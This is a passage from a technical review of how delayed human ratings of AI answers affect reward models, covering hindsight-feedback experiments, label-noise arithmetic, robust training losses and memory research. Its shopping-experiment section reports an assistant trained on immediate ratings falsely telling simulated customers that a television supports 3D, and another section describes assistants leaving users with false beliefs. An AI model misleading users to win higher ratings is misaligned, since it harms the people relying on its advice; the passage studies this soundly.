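| Scale | Rose | Fell | Unchanged | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | 17 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 31 | −0.38 | .045 |
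| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | 48 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 42 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 56 | +0.21 | .083 |

The p-value is the probability of a shift at least this large if ratings had no general tendency to rise or fall. Opinions became less favorable on all five scales, but only the drop in trust had a p-value below the conventional threshold of .05.

In interviews, participants said they changed their ratings because they had used the answer, checked it, or pieced together the original exchange. One participant followed an AI-written recipe, found parts of it confusing, looked for help on YouTube and was disappointed with the meal. She had not rated that conversation through BITE, so her experience illustrates how an outcome can change an opinion but doesn't explain any of the numbers in the table.

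Another participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed. The participant confirmed this with another source and lowered her opinion of the answer. Checking can also improve a rating. After discussing a school project with an assistant, one participant read several papers on the subject and then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy.

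To reassess an answer, participants also had to work out what they had asked, which parts they had used and what had happened since. One found this hard after a long conversation. Another said the repeated survey questions made her notice how readily the assistant agreed with her, so she began to take its praise less seriously. The study itself changed her standards, which is a separate effect from forgetting or learning how an answer turned out.

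### Why the drop in trust is hard to interpret

BITE's second ratings are weak evidence about forgetting because users could see the output when they made them. Participants also reviewed a summary of their recent activity when filling in a daily diary, which regularly reminded them of what they had asked. No comparison group rated the answers from memory after the same gap, or rated them again without a chance to learn anything new.

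The follow-up question may have encouraged participants to change their ratings, because people who are asked whether they would rate something differently after acting on it may feel that they should have reconsidered. Participants could also earn bonuses for regular check-ins and substantial written answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they are being studied may evaluate answers more critically than usual.

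The limits of the rating scale could explain part of the pattern too. If users first gave most answers a 5 for clarity and a 1 for harmfulness, ordinary inconsistency could only lower those clarity ratings and raise those harmfulness ratings. That would fit the 29 falls and no rises for clarity, and the 15 rises and no falls for harmfulness. The paper doesn't report the average initial ratings, which would help test this.

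The p-values suggest that very few people were behind some of these changes. If the 71 conversations were independent, 29 falls and no rises would give a p-value below one in a hundred million, not .068. The usual approximation for this test gives .068 when four people's averages all fall, and .083 when three people's averages all rise by the same amount. The researchers therefore probably compared averages for each participant, and perhaps only four of the eight ever lowered a clarity rating. The approximation is poor with so few people, and an exact calculation would give .125 for the four and .25 for the three.

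The result for trust is also weaker evidence because it was one of five tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of .045 or lower about one time in five.

It's also unclear how often participants had learned an outcome before their second rating. BITE matches an email to a conversation only if the words they share make up more than half of all the different words in the two combined. An email with 100 different words can therefore never match a conversation with more than 200. A short booking confirmation could not match a long itinerary, although travel bookings are the paper's main example of what BITE should detect. An email can also share many words with a conversation without the user having acted on anything.

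The median delay between the first and second ratings was 47.9 hours, with a standard deviation of only 11.9 hours. That is surprisingly regular for ratings that depend on when people open their email.

Most of the captured conversations (69%) were about homework, and only 5.8% were about travel. A student may not get a grade within two days, so many of the late ratings could reflect a second look at the answer rather than the results of using it. Users trusted some answers less after two days, but the study had no independent measure of how good the answers were, so we can't tell whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they cannot separate better judgment from changed expectations or hindsight bias.

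### Training an assistant on simulated outcomes

Usefulness is easier to measure when the user has a precise requirement, such as a television that plays 3D films. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used shopping tasks of this kind to compare assistants trained on ratings given before the customer learned the outcome with assistants trained on ratings given afterward.

They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation includes a forecast, and that the assistant can influence that forecast. An assistant trained to earn high ratings can therefore succeed by giving good advice or by making people too optimistic. In simplified form, their theory compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

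foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Utility measures how well things turn out for the user. The conversation affects both values by influencing what the user decides to do. It also affects the foresight value by shaping the beliefs the user relies on to judge that decision, so a false claim can make a bad purchase look good.

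In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Option A ($1,807) and option B ($1,475) could both play them. Option C cost $953, but its description had no information about 3D support. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three could play 3D films, so the customer bought C. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that C's 3D support was unspecified, and the customer bought B.

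Liang and colleagues score buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. A suitable product's score is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. Option B scores 1, and A scores 1,475 / 1,807, or 0.82. If C can't play 3D films, it scores −1, even though the customer left the conversation believing it was the best buy.

A language model, not a person, played the customer and provided the training ratings. It consulted two chatbots, made its purchases and chose which service it preferred. For immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, it was first shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. The shopping, restaurant and course-advice tasks each had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In a separate check with people, the simulated customer's preference matched the majority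 view in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios the true agreement rate could still be about 70%.

A simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to help. If the simulation ignores what the assistant told the customer, the assistant cannot get a better rating by distorting the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, as the assistant. After training on immediate feedback, its average utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. Utility was 0.18 when training used outcomes simulated by a much larger model, and 0.12 when it used outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B itself.

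The assistant trained on immediate feedback looked better, however, when judged by customers' satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, satisfaction was 0.97 for that assistant and 0.41 for the one trained with the larger model's simulated outcomes.

The theory also implies that it is better to see more of the outcome. If an evaluator compares two conversations after seeing N steps of what followed, the difference in value can be wrong by at most

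γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and about 0.4 when N is 30.

This formula has no term for forgetting, so under it, waiting longer always helps. Real users who wait 30 days to see how advice turned out will have forgotten some of the advice. Simulation avoids this problem by showing evaluators a long-term outcome within minutes, while they still remember the conversation.

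### Before and after the outcome, within five minutes

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and was told which feature they needed. They could ask the assistant about the required feature or about prices, and they received answers it had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement, while those who hadn't bought anything received no new information. Everyone then rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

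| Assistant's training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The regret rate is how often buyers returned the product. Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two assistants, although one was much more useful. Afterwards, they rated the more useful one higher. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, first ratings also had no detectable correlation with how well each person had done.

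The median participant finished in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so forgetting can explain very little of the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The average drop probably understates the effect of the news on buyers, because it includes people who bought nothing. If those people were a fifth of the group and didn't change their ratings, buyers' ratings fell by about 1.4 points on average.

Unsurprisingly, people give lower ratings when an experimenter has just told them that their purchase failed. They had no money at stake, and the outcome was a single clear fact. Real outcomes are rarely so easy to attribute to an assistant. The experiment is good evidence that people use clear outcome information when they have it, but the effect would probably be smaller for most everyday advice.

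Someone who buys nothing after being wrongly told that no product is suitable may never discover the mistake. Users mostly learn about the options they choose, so even a well-informed late rating can miss the harm done by advice that put them off a good one.

### Same delay, different knowledge

Another way to isolate outcome information is to tell only some people the outcome and have everyone give their ratings at the same point. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did this with 420 students. The students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from an AI system on five of them. For the first four, the AI either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question.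 Some students talked with the AI, and others saw only a one-line recommendation.

Students who learned the correct answers rated the accurate adviser as more reliable, more likeable and less often wrong than the inaccurate one. Among students who did not learn the answers, the adviser's accuracy made no clear difference to these ratings. Those who had talked with the adviser still differed in how persuasive and deceptive they found it.

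Two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues indicate how large the difference can be. In one, students who learned the correct answers rated the accurate adviser 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the inaccurate one 2.5. In the other, a similar experiment where students did not learn the answers, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a gap that could be due to chance. The randomized experiment is more convincing because the two earlier ones took place at different times with different students.

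However, knowing that an adviser's earlier answers were right does not show whether its next answer is right. In the randomized experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, which the student had initially answered correctly with high confidence. Among students whose adviser had been accurate on earlier questions, 67% accepted this wrong answer if they had seen that the earlier advice was right, compared with 38% if they had not. The adviser's record justified their higher opinion of it, but that opinion made them worse at judging the next answer.

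The same could happen with late ratings of AI outputs. A user who has learned that an assistant is usually right may give its answer about a particular tax rule a high rating because of that reputation, without having learned whether the answer was right. The developer would need to know which outcomes the user had seen.

### Regret in ratings of deployed assistants

Companies have far more ratings from ordinary users than researchers can collect in experiments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their own values. In one common pattern, the assistant wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner.

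Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. But thumbs-up rates were well below average when the transcript showed signs that a user had already acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really their own. In a separate sample, some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it, with one complaining that "it wasn't me".

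These lower ratings are consistent with users changing their minds after seeing the consequences. They also partly result from how the conversations were classified, because expressions of regret often helped to identify them. The analysis doesn't compare early and late ratings from the same user, so it can't show that anyone's opinion got worse.

Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief received more thumbs up than average. In the separate sample, most such users still held the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Waiting longer for a rating would not make it more accurate in these cases unless the user discovered the error.

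Most later regret is probably missing from the data. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so a user who regretted following advice but never returned to that conversation would look satisfied. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gave no figures on how often users' opinions change.

### Separating forgetting from outcome information

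A raw difference between early and late averages combines forgetting, outcome information and anything else that has changed:

late average − early average = effect of forgetting + effect of outcome information + other changes

Ratings can also change because users' standards or moods have changed, or because a different mix of people responded. Suppose an average rating falls from 4.2 to 3.4 in a month. Users discovering mistakes could explain the whole drop of 0.8, or discovered mistakes could have lowered ratings by 1.1 while forgotten annoyances raised them by 0.3. If the mistakes had lowered ratings by only 0.3, the average would not have changed, and the developer might wrongly conclude that neither process had occurred.

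A comparison group can distinguish these cases. Suppose randomly chosen users also waited a month but had no way to learn the outcome, and their average was 4.5. The rise of 0.3 would be due to forgetting and any other changes that come with time, and the difference of 1.1 between 4.5 and 3.4 would be the effect of learning the outcome. To isolate the effect of forgetting the output, another group would have to see the output again when rating it after the same month.

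The effects of forgetting and of learning the outcome may not simply add up. A user who remembers an assistant's warning that hotel prices might change may forgive it when they do. A user who has forgotten the warning knows only that the prices were wrong, and may blame the assistant. Learning the outcome would then lower the second user's rating more, and the first user's rating would be fairer.

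Whether the late ratings are more accurate depends on what they are meant to measure. In the shopping experiment, learning the outcome brought ratings closer to true utility but further from how satisfied people had felt during the conversation.

The experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues show how outcome information can affect ratings when people have had almost no time to forget. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of forgetting by randomly assigning people to rate AI outputs from memory after different delays. The closest equivalent is the hotel-review experiment by Wei and colleagues, which used random delays of up to ten days.

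## What errors in late ratings do to a reward model

A reward model learns from the choices people record, including the mistaken ones. Random mistakes weaken the signal, which a developer can compensate for with more data, but more data does not correct mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer. No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on ratings from memory with one trained on immediate ratings. The evidence therefore comes from arithmetic and from experiments in which researchers deliberately altered preference data, mostly about AI outputs.

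### Random flips

Suppose 90% of raters have a settled preference for answer A over answer B, but each rater records the opposite choice with probability e, the flip rate. If p is the share who really prefer A, the share of recorded choices for A is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to correct for mistaken choices. With e = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds. The true difference is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, but a reward model that fits the recorded choices learns ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

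The better answer still gets the higher reward as long as the flip rate is below one half, but the difference in reward shrinks, most of all when the preference is clear. Even if every rater prefers A, a flip rate of 0.2 means that only 80% of the recorded choices favor it, so the learned difference can't exceed ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference shrinks less, from 0.41 to 0.24.

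Rating errors affect close pairs differently, by increasing the data needed to tell which answer is better. If 55% of raters prefer A, about 400 choices are enough for the lead to be twice its standard error. With a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded share falls to 53%, and it takes about 1,100 choices. In general, a flip rate of e multiplies the data needed for close pairs by 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Recorded share when 90% prefer A | Learned reward difference | Data needed for close pairs |
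|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |

A real reward model learns from many different pairs at once, so the amount of data it needs won't match the last column exactly. But *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) also finds, in its theoretical analysis, that the amount of data required rises sharply when errors are common or when good and bad answers are hard to separate.

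A large dataset can make up for many errors of this kind. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated choices differed from the error-free ones, but the results followed the same mathematical trend, though less closely. The researchers suspect that averaging out the errors takes more comparisons. They generated the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which makes errors most likely between answers of nearly equal quality.

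### From test-retest agreement to a flip rate

A developer can't observe flips directly but can ask people to choose twice. If both choices have the same flip rate and the errors are independent, the choices match when both are right or both are flipped:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement when ten people repeated their choices after three days. If each choice had the same independent probability e of being flipped, the two rounds would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 when e = 0.2. The 32% of choices that didn't match would therefore imply a flip rate of only 20%.

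Annotators' disagreement rate is easily confused with their error rate. Quan (2024) notes in *DMoERM* that annotators typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time, and infers that at least 25% of the data is noise. But if the annotators shared the same settled preferences and made independent errors, 75% agreement would imply that each flipped only about 15% of their labels. Even 15% might be too high, since annotators also disagree for good reasons.

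The 20% estimate from the three-day study is also uncertain, because the data don't fit the assumptions:

- Some of the mismatches were probably ties. Leaving those out would raise agreement to about 83% and lower the implied flip rate to about 9%.
- Errors were probably more common for weak preferences. Agreement of 58.6% for "slightly better" implies a flip rate of 29%, and 73.9% for "much better" implies 15%.
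- People may have remembered some of their first choices. If they simply repeated a fifth of them, the others matched only 60% of the time, and the flip rate was about 28%.

Some people may not have had a settled preference. Someone who picks A with a probability of 80% each time will also match their earlier choice 68% of the time, even with no flipped labels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on weak preferences like this, but want to separate them from answers given by people who had no opinion or were swayed by the question's wording.

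Errors may also be more common in late choices than in immediate ones. Suppose 65% of choices made from memory match the immediate choices. If the immediate choices have a flip rate of 10%, the late ones have a flip rate of about 31%. Assuming equal rates would give 23% for both, which overstates the errors in the immediate choices and understates those in the late ones.

### Errors that don't average out

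A shift that affects two answers' ratings equally cancels in a comparison, but different delays can shift the ratings unequally. In the illustrative equation for late ratings, suppose a user expects a 3, sees an answer worth 4.5, and retains 60% of the difference. The user's late score will be 3.9, which is lower than the score for an answer worth 4.2 that the user rated at once. A developer who builds a pair from these scores will record the wrong winner, and collecting more pairs in the same way will repeat the mistake.

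If the user rates both answers late, the scores are 3.9 and 3.72, still in the right order. But the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.18, while the random error in each score may be as large as before. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse answer scores higher 40% of the time instead of 34%. Memory that pulls every score toward the same expectation can therefore also make random error reverse more rankings.

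People may also remember some features of an answer better than others. Suppose answer A is friendlier than answer B, which adds 1 to its reward, but less accurate, which subtracts 1.5. The true difference is −0.5, so about 38% of raters choose A immediately. If raters later remember 90% of the difference in tone but only 40% of the difference in accuracy, the remembered difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and about 57% choose A. A reward model trained on the late choices would give tone more than twice as much weight, relative to accuracy, as it should.

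The same could happen with endings if raters remember how a session finished better than a factual error halfway through. These retention figures are invented, and nobody has measured retention for AI outputs. Test-retest agreement would be a poor way to detect this problem, because a rater who forgets the error both times can make the same wrong choice twice.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices in two datasets about a simulated robotic hand contradicted the task's true reward 60% and 55% of the time. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so these rates are hard to explain by random error alone. People may have been judging something the reward formula left out, though the researchers treat the contradictions as noise. The result does not directly concern delayed ratings.

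### A hypothesis about the state of the rater

Shared working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an assistant with human preferences. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most of the evidence on annotators' stress comes from content moderation, not from people comparing AI answers.

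Their calculation also applies to delay. If a fraction f of the choices come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing A by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of choices shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. For delay, f would be the share of ratings given late, and δ would be the average effect of lateness on that kind of pair. Nobody has measured that effect either.

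Training the assistant can magnify a small reward advantage. Developers usually penalize the assistant for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds of producing the favored answer by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With Δr = 0.12, the odds rise by 13% if λ is 1, but more than triple if λ is 0.1.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift, and the shift is harder to measure if raters who work together make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

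### Experiments with altered preference data

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by flipping choices on purpose. In an early example, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models to write summaries and continue dialogues. They used a larger reward model both to supply the correct choices and to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

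Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10-percentage-point increase in flips reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% but did harm at 50%. The pattern was similar whether the flips were uniform, were more common on close pairs, or came from random errors in each answer's score. None of these errors consistently favored a feature such as tone, so the experiment doesn't show that systematic errors are equally tolerable.

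In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs of AI answers, with different shares of the choices flipped. The average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. The formula for random flips predicts halving at 19% for pairs where one answer is preferred 90% of the time, and at 25% for pairs where preferences are almost evenly split. The smaller model roughly matched the prediction, and the larger one withstood more flips than predicted.

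A developer who checked only accuracy, the share of test pairs a reward model puts in the right order, could easily miss the damage. With 10% of choices flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Random flips don't normally change which of two answers the model scores higher, and accuracy ignores the size of the difference. The test data also had errors. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

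The weakened models were also worse at picking good answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best. The model trained with 50% of the choices flipped did no better than random picking, as judged by a reward model trained on the unaltered choices. Yet its own scores for the answers it picked kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer relying on those scores would have seen an improvement.

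Randomly flipping raters' choices can strengthen a reward model's systematic preference for longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with unaltered data to 0.29 with 30% of choices flipped. The model probably relies more on simple cues when the choices carry less information about quality.

Wu also tested whether it matters which choices are wrong. With a random 30% of choices flipped, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the unaltered model. With the closest 30% of pairs flipped instead, it ranked 40% differently. Late ratings should also suffer most on close pairs, where forgotten details matter most, but forgetting would cause milder errors than Wu's flips. Wu reversed every one of those close choices, which teaches the model the opposite of the right order, while a rater who has forgotten the difference would choose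 at random and be right about half the time. Gao and colleagues' close-pair errors were of this milder kind, which may be why they did no more harm than uniform flips.

An error in how strongly someone prefers an answer reduces a reward model's accuracy less than a reversed choice does. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Average accuracy on a standard test was 84.3% without errors, and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when 25% to 100% of the labels were moved one level up or down. It fell to 75.7% when half the labels were completely random.

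Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level errors a systematic shift, although each label was equally likely to move up or down. Such errors largely cancel out, and a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into a preference for the other answer. The result is encouraging if delay only makes raters less precise about how much better an answer was. It doesn't apply if late ratings all shift in the same direction, such as toward the friendlier answer.

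### Training methods that allow for errors

If a developer knows the flip rate, the training formula can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) develops a correction that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as subtracting the contribution of flipped choices. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains an assistant directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, but the same correction works for reward models:

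corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a record favoring A and 1.31 for a record favoring B. With e = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the rater really prefers A, 80% of the records favor A and 20% favor B. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on error-free data.

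The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies random variation, and the formula can't be used at a flip rate of one half because the divisor is zero. The developer also needs a good estimate of e. The guide lists 5% to 20% as typical, while Gao and colleagues cite research in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices were wrong by an expert standard. If early choices have a flip rate of 10% and late ones 30%, using 20% for all of them would overcorrect the early ones and undercorrect the late ones.

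*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids needing to know the flip rate by using losses whose values for the two possible records always add up to a constant. One such loss is 1 minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.27 for a record of A and 0.73 for a record of B, which add up to 1. Random flips then scale the average loss and add a constant, so the same rewards remain best at any flip rate below one half. This simple argument assumes that the flip rate is the same for every pair.

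Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. They tested the method by flipping choices in a pattern that depended on such features, then training a small language model with DPO. On one dataset with 40% of choices flipped, the model put 51.9% of test pairs in the right order after ordinary training, 47.7% after training with a correction that used a single flip rate, and 70.8% after training with their method. Without added flips, the figures were 68.2%, 70.1% and 73.1%.

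These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the flips depended partly on length and the correction could use length to predict them. They still show that using one average flip rate can fail badly when errors are concentrated in certain pairs. A developer could add the delay before a rating to the features, although nobody has published a test of this.

Another approach is to give less weight to choices that seem unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by adding a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

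P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias in human reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy. β falls as that estimate rises, and a choice with β close to 0 has little influence on the rewards.

In their main test, Horter and colleagues simulated data in which three of every four choices favored a biased answer. A language model trained with a fixed β of 1 gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with a separate β for each choice and 42.4% for the original model without this training. Other fixed values of β didn't help, which makes sense because multiplying every reward difference by the same number doesn't change which answers the choices favor.

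The method depends on the judging model detecting the bias. When it detected a type of bias more than 85% of the time, performance on that type improved by over 80 percentage points. When detection was close to chance, there was almost no improvement. The questions also had known correct answers, which most preferences don't have. A judging model might detect that a rater chose an answer with a factual error, but not whether the rater forgot the error or cared more about something else.

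Giving every late rating a low weight would be simpler, but it could discount the best-informed ones. In the shopping experiments on hindsight, training on ratings given after the outcome produced more useful assistants. A sensible weight would therefore depend on the delay and on what the rater had forgotten and learned.

### What a data collector can do

The easiest precaution is to record when the user received the output, when they rated it, whether they could see it again, and whether they knew how it had turned out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend using such timestamps to look for drift within working sessions and sudden changes over time. A change in the topics, the model or the instructions could produce the same pattern, so the analysis has to account for those first.

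Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in different sessions to find answers given without a real opinion. A small sample of repeated items gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate. Under the simple assumptions above, 68% agreement on 75 independent pairs is compatible with flip rates from about 13% to 31%. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%.

Raters should make the second choice without seeing the first, because showing people their earlier choice and asking them to confirm it is a poor check. In another of Wu's experiments, participants chose between two AI answers and then explained their choice, but on some trials the next page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't object in 91% of the 200 cases, although some may have noticed without saying so.

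With enough ratings at different delays, a developer can include delay in the reward model's training formula. One possible version is

P(A chosen after delay t) = σ(β(t)(r_A − r_B) + γ(t)(x_A − x_B))

Here x is a feature that raters might favor more after a delay, such as friendliness, and γ(t) is the extra weight it gets after a delay of t. For immediate ratings, β is 1 and γ is 0. In the earlier example with tone and accuracy, the true reward difference was −0.5, but raters remembered it as 0.3. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so it can explain the late choices without changing the true rewards.

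Delay alone has no effect in this formula when two answers are equally good and equally friendly, because a shift that applies to both cancels out. Late choices are still less informative. With β = 0.4, about six of them provide as much information about a close pair as one immediate choice.

The estimates of β and γ are trustworthy only if the early and late ratings cover similar outputs and come from similar people. If users wait longer to rate difficult tasks, errors caused by difficulty may be attributed to delay. Assigning delays at random solves this. The formula also needs a separate term for what raters have learned about the outcome, because otherwise a justified change of mind may look like forgetting.

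A developer without enough data for such a model can at least avoid comparing scores given after different delays. If raters choose directly between two answers, they judge both at the same time, though they may have seen one more recently than the other. If only separate scores are available, the developer can pair answers that the same person rated after similar delays. This leaves fewer pairs to train on, but it keeps an answer worth 4.5 from losing to one worth 4.2 just because the user rated it a month later.

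## Experiments on restoring the original context of a memory

Developers may be able to prevent some errors in late ratings, rather than correct for them in training, by helping raters remember the original exchange. Psychologists have long studied context reinstatement, the restoring of the circumstances in which someone first experienced something. They have taken people back to the same room, asked them to imagine it, or shown them pictures of it. The experiments below tested memory for words and witnessed events, not AI outputs.

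### Cues that people stored with the memory

In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out the principle of encoding specificity. A cue helps someone retrieve a memory only if the person stored information about that cue along with the memory. A strong general association between the two is not enough.

Thomson and Tulving had tested the idea earlier, in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (1970). They had 180 students study lists of 24 words. Some students saw a word such as BLACK alone, some saw it beside a weakly related cue ("train"), and some beside a strongly related one ("white"). The students then tried to recall the words with no cues, with the weak cues or with the strong ones.

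| Studied with | Recalled with no cue | Recalled with weak cue | Recalled with strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 14.1 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| Weak cue | 10.7 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Strong cue | 12.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

The weak cues helped only students who had studied them with the words. The strong cues helped everyone, but they helped least when students had studied the weak cues. On a strict reading of the principle, the strong cues should not have helped those students at all.

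Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues, so in a second experiment they first gave students practice in using them. These students recalled about 18 of 24 words with the weak cues. When Thomson and Tulving switched to strong cues without warning, recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than with no cues. Confusion about the switch might have caused this drop, so a third experiment mixed both kinds of cue in each list. Thomson and Tulving count all three experiments as support for the principle.

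People may fail to recognize a word they studied when they see it again in a different context. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes the 1973 experiment, in which people studied pairs such as "whisky" and WATER. They later wrote down six words related to a new cue, such as "lake", and often included "water". When asked to circle any words they had studied, they recognized only 24% of the studied words they had just written. With the original cues, they recalled 63% of the studied words. "Whisky" had made them think of water as a drink, while "lake" made them think of it as a place to swim.

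Matching meanings explain only part of the effect. In a follow-up with 60 people, *Encoding specificity revisited* varied whether the cues at study and at test were similar or opposite in meaning to the studied word. When both cues were of the same kind, people recognized 46% to 53% of the words. They recognized 32% when the study cue was opposite and the test cue similar, but 46% when the order was reversed. A study cue that gives people more to think about may make a word easier to recognize later, whatever the test cue is.

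If the principle applies to AI outputs, showing users an old answer may not restore their original view of it. Suppose a father asks an assistant to explain interest rates so he can talk to his teenage daughter about saving, and he likes the simple answer. A month later he rereads it while comparing mortgages and finds it shallow. Reminding him of the talk with his daughter might help him recover his first judgement more than rereading the answer does.

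A cue also has to single out the right memory. Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, explain that a closer match between a cue and the original experience may help only if it makes the target memory easier to distinguish from other memories. The look of a chat window matches every conversation a user has had in it, so it is a poor cue for recalling any particular one. The name of the file the user was working on would probably be a better one.

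### The diver experiment

In the best-known experiment on physical surroundings, Godden and Baddeley (1975, *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*) had 16 divers on the Scottish coast listen to lists of 36 unrelated words, either sitting beside the water or about 20 feet below the surface. Each diver heard a list twice, copied some digits to clear the last words from short-term memory, and waited four minutes. The diver then had two minutes to write down as many words as possible, in the same place or the other one. Every diver did all four combinations of listening and recall locations, generally on different days.

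| Where divers learned the words | Words recalled on land | Words recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

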